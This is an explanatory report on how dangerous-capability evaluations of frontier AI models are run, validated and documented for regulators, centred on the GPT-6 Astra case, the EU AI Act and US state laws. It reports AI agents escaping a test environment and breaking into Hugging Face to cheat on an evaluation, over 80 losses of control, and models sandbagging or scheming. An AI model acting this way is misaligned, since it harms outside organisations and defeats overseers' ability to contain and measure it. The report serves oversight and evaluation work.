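# Documenting and comparing dangerous-capability evaluations for regulators

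## Dangerous-capability tests and the people who run them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern cyberattacks or the making of biological and chemical weapons. Others test for abilities that would let a model act for long periods outside human oversight. Both developers and third-party evaluators (outside organisations, private or governmental) run these tests. Companies and governments base high-stakes decisions about releasing models partly on the results, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries.

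Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Whether an impressive skill is dangerous therefore depends on the actor as much as on the model. A novice who wants a nuclear weapon has no centrifuges, and a clear explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't provide them. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has engineers and plants, so help with the layout of its centrifuges could matter a good deal.

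These tests are also better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at ruling it out. A model that fails to break into a test network may only have lacked a better prompt, more time or the right tools. Most evaluations of AI risk therefore tend to underestimate the worst case, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Capability, inclination and safeguards

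Documents that report capability tests often include two other kinds of test. Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the means and the opportunity. Safeguard tests measure how well the refusals, filters and monitoring around a deployed model prevent people from misusing its abilities.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of its safety work published on 1 September 2026, reports results from all three kinds of test for a single model, which OpenAI released two days later as GPT-6 Astra. To test capability, OpenAI ran ExploitBench, in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. To test safeguards, it used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test inclination, OpenAI set very hard or impossible hacking tasks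 in a simulated environment where the model had a tempting shortcut, attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

On these figures, the more capable model also behaved better. But a model can also lack a dangerous capability and still behave badly. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated versions of dangerous tools, and models under pressure often chose the high-risk tool even though they could not have carried out the harmful action unaided.

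Mixing up the three kinds of test leads to wrong conclusions. If an evaluator leaves safeguards on during a capability test, each refusal counts as a failure and the model looks weaker than it is. If the evaluator turns them off, the score measures the model's ability but gives little indication of what an ordinary user could obtain. A single real event can involve what all three kinds of test measure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for information that would help them cheat on the test.

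### Formats

The cheapest format is the automated question set. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions, and a program, often another language model working from an expert's marking guide, grades the answers. In a typical example from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of one model, human experts scored 22.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, scored 40.7% (±8.3 points). Question sets cover many topics quickly but do not resemble the way people use a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, warned in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* against making strong claims from automated tests alone.

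In an agent task, the model must carry out a job. The evaluator places it in a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. Many cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find text hidden on a target computer, so scoring is automatic. AISI used such tasks for its report of 30 April 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Today reported that the model averaged 71.4% on the hardest set and needed 10 minutes 22 seconds for one reverse-engineering task that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

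A cyber range is a larger version of the same thing, a simulated network in which the model must plan and complete a multi-step attack. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional research company. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems, and must gain administrative control of the research department's Windows computers without a deliberately planted way in (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

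In expert probing, or red-teaming, a specialist tests the model by interacting with it for hours or days. AISI distinguishes probing by scenario, where the expert works through the known steps of, say, a particular crime, from probing by goal, where the expert starts with a loose goal such as "make a lot of money" and sees how far the model gets. The method is flexible and gives a detailed picture, but AISI usually tests each scenario only once, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether red-teaming gives repeatable results at all.

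Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing a group that uses it with a group that uses existing tools such as internet search. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded (an invented figure), this would mean about 54% with the model. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-step physical work. So a model can beat virologists on a question set and greatly improve novices' written protocols, yet make no measurable difference to their laboratory work. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, which limits what it implies about current ones.

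Uplift studies take far more resources than question sets, so AISI tests in tiers. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result triggers a standard tier, which includes manual work and takes another one to two weeks. A large jump in ability can justify full red-teaming and uplift studies, which take several weeks.

### From threat model to decision

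A threat model, a task, a score and a capability threshold connect a test result to a decision. OpenAI took Astra through the whole process in less than a month and made choices throughout.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. OpenAI named two paths to severe cyber harm: malicious people using Astra to attack well-protected critical systems, and Astra itself taking unauthorised actions. If OpenAI had instead started with a criminal gang attacking thousands of badly maintained small firms, its tests would have needed easier targets and a measure of how many victims the gang could reach in a day.

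ExploitBench uses known flaws, and OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data might have included some of the answers. It therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. The set is small enough that each flaw moves the score by five percentage points, but adding older flaws would have raised the same suspicion. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also had experts direct Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found unknown flaws and linked them into working attacks.

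A score depends on which version of the model was tested. OpenAI's figures are for Astra with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for defensive security work, rather than in the default configuration that most customers get. Those permissions are appropriate for measuring what the model can do, but the default configuration would be better for measuring what the public can do with it.

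OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a level called Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the definition. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The wording does not quantify "many" or define "hardened". People at OpenAI read the evidence and judged that Astra had reached this level; no score on ExploitBench or any other test is enough by itself to establish that.

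On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting for firmer proof, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September with stronger safeguards. A small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities first. OpenAI weighed the capability result against the safeguard and propensity results and judged the remaining risk low enough for release. Another company, or a regulator, might have weighed them differently.

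Outside evaluators described GPT-6 Astra's limits differently. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported 100% average success on the firm's individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm saw a meaningful risk to real systems, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI reported on 1 December that, with safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra had solved the Zero Energy network in every completed run. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a router misconfiguration gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended.

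These findings may all be correct, because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI attacked different targets under different conditions, and "hardened" did not necessarily mean the same thing in each case. But a regulator cannot tell from the headlines whether they are. The regulator needs to find out whether the evaluator recorded and justified the choices behind the result, whether that justification would hold up under examination by an official who can ask for the evidence, and whether the result can be compared with others, whether from another evaluator, another developer's model or the next release.

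### Who runs the tests

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit known for estimating task-completion time horizons, which measure a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. In 2026 it also investigated the Hugging Face break-in and assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks.

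Apollo Research works mainly on scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, so many of its tests examine what a model is inclined to do. It has run evaluations for all the major laboratories. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and setting up a separate team to build products for monitoring AI agents. In September it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

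AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has built up its testing team since November 2023. As a state body, it can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of Zero Energy. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. The two have written joint guidance on analysing logs from test runs. CSIS wants CAISI to coordinate tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

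The EU AI Office, by contrast, supervises developers. It is the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Companies that have signed the EU Code of Practice send it a safety and security document, called the Model Report, for each of their most capable models.

Government evaluators also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026 as the Network completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* covers existing automated evaluations. It excludes agent tasks, expert assessment, uplift studies,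 propensity tests, safeguard tests and the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices carry over to agent tasks. Most of the evidence that decided Astra's case therefore falls outside its scope. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round will give particular attention to agents.

### The pace of releases in 2026

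In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By the end of the month AISI had reported on GPT-5.5, which scored 2.8 points above Mythos on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks. In July AISI tested two models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and planned to add a third, Kimi K3, whose weights were due at the end of that month. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) publicly described that model's performance on Zero Energy 89 days later, and already covered its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

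Evaluators have much less time before a release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI estimates that even its lightest tier takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting.

Long agent tasks make the squeeze worse. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator doing these runs one at a time would finish only three in a week. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 a run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved the range in all 12 attempts, though the five hours in the headline is about a third of the median. Twelve runs at the median would take nearly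 eight days in sequence and cost about $2,000. Running them in parallel saves most of that time, but someone still has to check what the model did, and the median run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

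## What regulators can demand to see

The European Union gives regulators the strongest legal powers to check the choices behind a test result. Since 2 August 2026, its 2024 AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from AI developers and run its own tests on their models. Three American states have also passed laws, but these rely mostly on documents that developers write and publish themselves. California's attorney general has gone to court under older law.

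### From Article 55 to the Model Report

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market) must evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 55 doesn't specify a test, a passing score or a number of runs.

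The Code of Practice gives more detail. It is voluntary, but a provider can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign must show that it has another adequate way to comply. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The part on severe risks is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties in that chapter.

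A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk. The Framework sets out when during development the company will run lighter tests, which risk tiers it uses, and its criteria for calling a risk acceptable, with a justification for each. The company must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before it releases a model. Before release, it must also complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections and repeat the assessment. The lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's quality rules for evaluations, such as those on elicitation and external evaluators. A quick automated test during training can therefore be much less rigorous than the tests behind the release decision and still comply with the Code.

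The company then sends the AI Office its Model Report, normally by the time of release. On evaluations, the report must include:

- all results that bear on the model's systemic risks
- how the company ran the tests, which tasks it used, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines where there are any, and between model versions and test settings
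- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- any available reports from external evaluators.

The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It can do less for a model it shows to be "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

Five samples are enough to show what a task looks like but too few to reveal uncommon problems. If a model cheats in 10% of its runs, the chance that five random samples include at least one such run is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If it cheats in 2% of runs, the chance falls to about 10%, and even 50 samples would raise it only to about 64%. The Code also requires companies to hand over particular runs that matter for understanding a risk, but a company can only hand over runs it has noticed. An official who suspects a rare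 problem should ask for many more samples.

### Documents, tests and corrections

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act let the Commission go beyond what a company volunteers. Under Article 91 it can request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Access can be through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

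Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The 3% is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

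The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. It also has limited capacity. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) reports that just over 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100.

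### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

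In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, described the safety questions put to AI developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A regulator therefore now asks about the level of access set in a contract between a developer and an evaluator.

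Virkkunen didn't name the recipients. She confirmed only that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models, and that the Commission had left out others it was already in close contact with. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission put the total at more than 30 companies. Euractiv gave that figure for the questions about copyright, so the number that had to answer safety questions may be much smaller.

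In October, OpenAI and Anthropic were named as recipients of AI Office requests about incidents in which their models broke into outside organisations during tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. OpenAI's case was the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's involved three organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Public accounts don't make clear whether these requests were the August letters or later ones. Neither the wording of the questions nor the companies' answers are public, so evaluators can't yet learn from them how detailed a record satisfies the Office.

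Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, a doubt raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A company becomes a provider by putting a model on the market, but OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. The Code expects signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and can't extend the Act. The Commission would have a stronger case over a model that the company later sold in Europe.

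### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. SB 53 omits the annual outside audits and additional disclosure of testing that an earlier California bill, which never became law, would have required, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

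New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed a heavily amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits (DLA Piper, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). KPMG describes the audits as annual compliance checks. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own framework without repeating any of the company's tests.

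Congress has drafted legislation but not passed it. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. Either draft, if enacted, could remove the state duties before Illinois's first audit.

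The argument for the states' approach is that the law should start with transparency because technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes this view. Under these laws, though, a state official mostly sees the developer's own summary of a test, while the AI Office can ask for the runs themselves.

### California's suit against OpenAI

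On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The case concerns how OpenAI contained and monitored its tests, and has little to do with whether the scores were accurate.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims about testing. The first is that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The second is that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring and then breaking its own internal policies.

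The state also criticizes OpenAI for removing safeguards while it experiments with its models. This criticism is weaker, because removing safeguards is ordinary practice in a capability test. But safety then depends entirely on containing the test, and the state has a stronger case on containment.

The two sides also disagree about records. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported this as an accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. In a statement quoted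 by Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports.

No court has ruled on these allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state can use court procedures to demand logs, alerts and internal messages about the tests. The court orders that California wants would probably matter more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. A court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of misled customers, and reach a far larger sum.

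### The case for making developers defend their assumptions

Access to documents helps only if they contain the reasoning behind a test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argued that any regulation based on evaluations should force developers to write that reasoning down. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their argument runs as follows:

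1. A model's failure on a test is evidence of safety only if certain assumptions hold.
2. Developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions.
3. Without a justification, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the test itself.
4. Regulators should therefore require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and should halt development where the defence fails.

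The first premise depends on three assumptions about existing models. The threat model must cover every relevant way to cause harm. A model that fails the proxy task, a safer or simpler stand-in for the dangerous one, must also be unable to do the dangerous task. And the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability.

GPT-6 Astra did poorly at evading detection in Irregular's 2026 tests, which is reassuring about attacks on a company with a good security team. The result means little for a small firm where nobody monitors the network, because an attacker there has no need to hide. In the Hugging Face attack, also in 2026, the danger came from the test itself, which shows how hard it is to write a complete threat model. California calls the attack foreseeable, and it may have been, but OpenAI's precautions did not stop it.

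But the premise applies only to reassuring results. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level, it did not need to prove that it had found everything the model could do. It did need further assumptions to decide that its safeguards made the model safe enough to release.

On the second premise, Barnett and Thiergart separate misuse by people from harm that an AI system causes on its own. They think developers who understand the threats as well as the attackers do, and who test versions of the model without safety training, might be able to justify their assumptions about misuse. They see no way to justify such assumptions for autonomous systems at present, because a system might find ways to cause harm that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

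Predictions about future models need even more assumptions. Developers watch for precursors, weaker abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, but this works only if the gap between them leaves enough time to react. In AISI's cyber ranges the gap was about five months, from Mythos's success on the easier network in April to the release of Astra, which solved the hardest one. That is a short time to prepare new precautions, and nobody could have known in April how long the gap would be. Two years after *Declare and Justify*, this premise still looks largely right.

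The third premise is too strong. A failed test is still evidence when the assumptions are uncertain, though its strength depends on them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator puts the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 20%, and that a model without the ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability would fail one time in ten, a failed test lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If poor elicitation would make it fail half the time, the probability falls only to about 11%. The evaluator can draw a conclusion in either case, but has to defend the assumed failure rate. A regulator could ask for that rate and the reasons for it, instead of asking whether an assumption is justified.

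Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They say many assumptions cannot meet that standard today, so the rule would immediately stop much of the work on the most capable models. Someone who thinks the risks are catastrophic may accept that. A regulator who doesn't would have to either refuse nearly every application or start accepting weak justifications, and the second seems more likely.

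In a milder version, the company treats a model as dangerous until it can show otherwise. OpenAI did roughly this in August, when it restricted internal work with Astra before it had firm proof. The burden of proof stays with the developer, but failing to meet it leads to precautions instead of a complete stop. EU law is more lenient. The Code requires signatories to justify their judgement that a risk is acceptable, but a poor justification does not automatically halt anything, and the Commission needs its own evidence before it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk.

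### Choices that evidence cannot settle

Some of the choices a regulator needs to see are matters of judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's documentation of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, reasoning that the model could have done the task but would not. This guards against underestimating the model but sometimes overestimates it. Suppose a model completes 60 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 10. Its score is 70% under OpenAI's rule, 60% if refusals count as failures, and about 67% if the evaluator leaves them out.

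OpenAI disclosed this choice but was not required to identify it as a choice. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring after release. Developers would state what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office would not tell them what to decide, but it could compare companies and ask those that regularly differed from the others to explain why.

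This proposal is easier to adopt than the rule in *Declare and Justify*, because a company can comply today by describing what it does. It is also weaker, because a company could fully describe a bad choice without changing it. The line between judgement and fact is less clear than the proposal implies. An evaluator could settle much of the question about refusals by testing a version of Astra that doesn't refuse. A useful entry in the taxonomy would therefore require the developer to say whether it could have run such a test, and why it didn't.

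Developers object that heavy reporting takes time from the people who do the safety work. This is a real burden when a company releases models a few months apart and answers to regulators in Brussels and several states. But anyone who runs a test has already chosen the tasks, the prompts and the scoring rule, so recording them takes little extra work. Defending each choice to outside experts takes much longer. The Code partly addresses the objection by tying the level of detail to the size of the risk and letting companies reuse earlier assessments that still apply.

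A regulator could save more of that time by asking for a full defence only where a choice affects the decision. In the example with 100 tasks, the model would cross a capability threshold of 50% under all three ways of counting refusals, so one line in the report would be enough. The model would cross a threshold of 65% under OpenAI's rule but stay below it if refusals counted as failures, so in that case the company should have to explain its choice in detail.

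## Choosing tasks and showing what a result is evidence of

Validity is the degree to which a test score supports the claim that someone draws from it. A score supports some claims better than others, so a regulator who wants to know whether a test is valid has to start with the evaluator's claim.

### Construct, internal and external validity

A construct is the specific ability the evaluator wants to measure. Construct validity is how well the score reflects that ability rather than a different one. Internal validity is how correct the score is for the test itself, without errors from leaked answers, broken software or bad grading. External validity is how well the result holds outside the test.

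On the Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% and human experts scored 22.0%. Suppose an evaluator who has never tried the model in a laboratory claims, based on these scores, that it would help a novice make a virus.

The claim could fail on internal validity if the model saw some of the questions and answers in training, or if the marking guide contains mistakes, because 40.7% would then be the wrong number. Even if the number is right, the claim could fail on construct validity. The evaluator wants to measure skill at working out why an experiment has failed, but a model might get some questions right by recalling textbook facts. Even if the questions do measure that skill, the claim could fail on external validity, because a novice at a laboratory bench has to notice the problem, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand, while a written question supplies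 the description. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models tested this directly and found no significant effect.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Evaluators can replace leaked questions with new ones, but no number of written questions will show what happens in a laboratory.

### From threat model to task

An evaluator justifies a task by using the threat model to find the limiting step, where most attackers fail today and where help would change the outcome most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has three steps and that attackers who reach each step succeed at it 90%, 5% and 80% of the time. The whole attack then works 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 3.6% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 4%, so a high score on a test of that step could reveal almost nothing about the danger. A model that raises success at the second step from 5% to 50% raises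 the success rate of the whole attack to 36%.

Evaluators usually can't test the limiting step itself safely or legally, so they use a proxy task, which introduces the assumption Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend. The evaluator should record each way in which the proxy is easier or harder than the real step. Failure on an easier proxy is reassuring and success on a harder one is alarming, but the opposite results may be weak evidence. Many proxies are easier in some ways and harder in others, so neither success nor failure can be interpreted on its own.

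The record should also explain how the evaluator judged difficulty. Irregular sorts the challenges in FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware, into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and it solved no Elite challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels, so the Hard challenges were no harder for it than the Easy ones. Chance may explain part of this pattern if the sets are small. But labels that reflect how hard a task is for people may not predict how hard it is for a model, so a regulator who reads that a model "solved Hard tasks" needs to know what the label is based on.

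To show coverage, the evaluator should list the steps in the threat model, the number of tasks that test each one, and the steps that no task tests. An average score can obscure a model's failure at a step that few tasks test. If a set has 18 tasks on breaking in and two on avoiding detection, a model that passes all of the first and none of the second scores 90%.

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, security professionals typically need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated attack. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The baseline is more useful if the evaluator records who the people were, what tools they had, whether their time was measured or estimated by an expert, and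 how those who gave up were counted.

The step counts also show why grading rules matter. Mythos scores 30% if only complete attacks count, but about 69% if each completed step earns credit. Either rule can be valid, depending on whether the evaluator wants to measure completed attacks or partial progress, but the evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

### The Zero Energy test

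AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in one sentence that its hardest cyber range tests whether models can "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" in a company network.

AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company. Zorz reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The model had to recover one credential for the research section's main administrator account. AISI gave it no guidance beyond that objective and no internet access.

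AISI planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. Planting a route guarantees that a solution exists, but the test then partly measures skill at finding what a puzzle-setter has hidden. Real companies don't plant routes, so leaving it out improves construct validity, but it also makes failure harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models' success showed that there was a way in, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures much more informative.

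GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out is reasonable, and because AISI disclosed it, a reader who disagrees can count it as a failure and get a success rate of 92%.

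A model that succeeds twelve times in a row may still fail on some runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak about one time in 20, so the result is hard to reconcile with a much lower rate. This calculation applies only to further runs on the same network. AISI has 23 successful runs, all on one network, and a claim about well-defended companies in general depends more on the number of networks tested than on the number of runs.

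The setup error changed what the test measured. AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network and take over its outward-facing machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without this step. AISI says they effectively started from a position of "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. This starting point is realistic, and many security teams test from it deliberately, so the result is still useful evidence of what the models can do from there. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

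AISI listed many other limits, which Thesis9 and Zorz summarise. Together they determine which claims the result can support.

| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| Both Astra models can take over this network unaided once they can reach its internal services | Yes, in all 23 completed runs |
| They are much better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, under AISI's conditions. Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts |
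| They can break into such a network from outside | No. The setup error let them skip part of the job |
| They can avoid a security team, keep their access or cause damage | No. Nobody was monitoring the network, and the task ended with one credential |
| A customer could do the same with the public version | No. AISI had the safeguards off |
| They make human attackers more effective | No. AISI did not measure this |
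| They can do no more than this | No. A better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results |

A "no" here means only that Zero Energy is not evidence for the claim, which may still be true.

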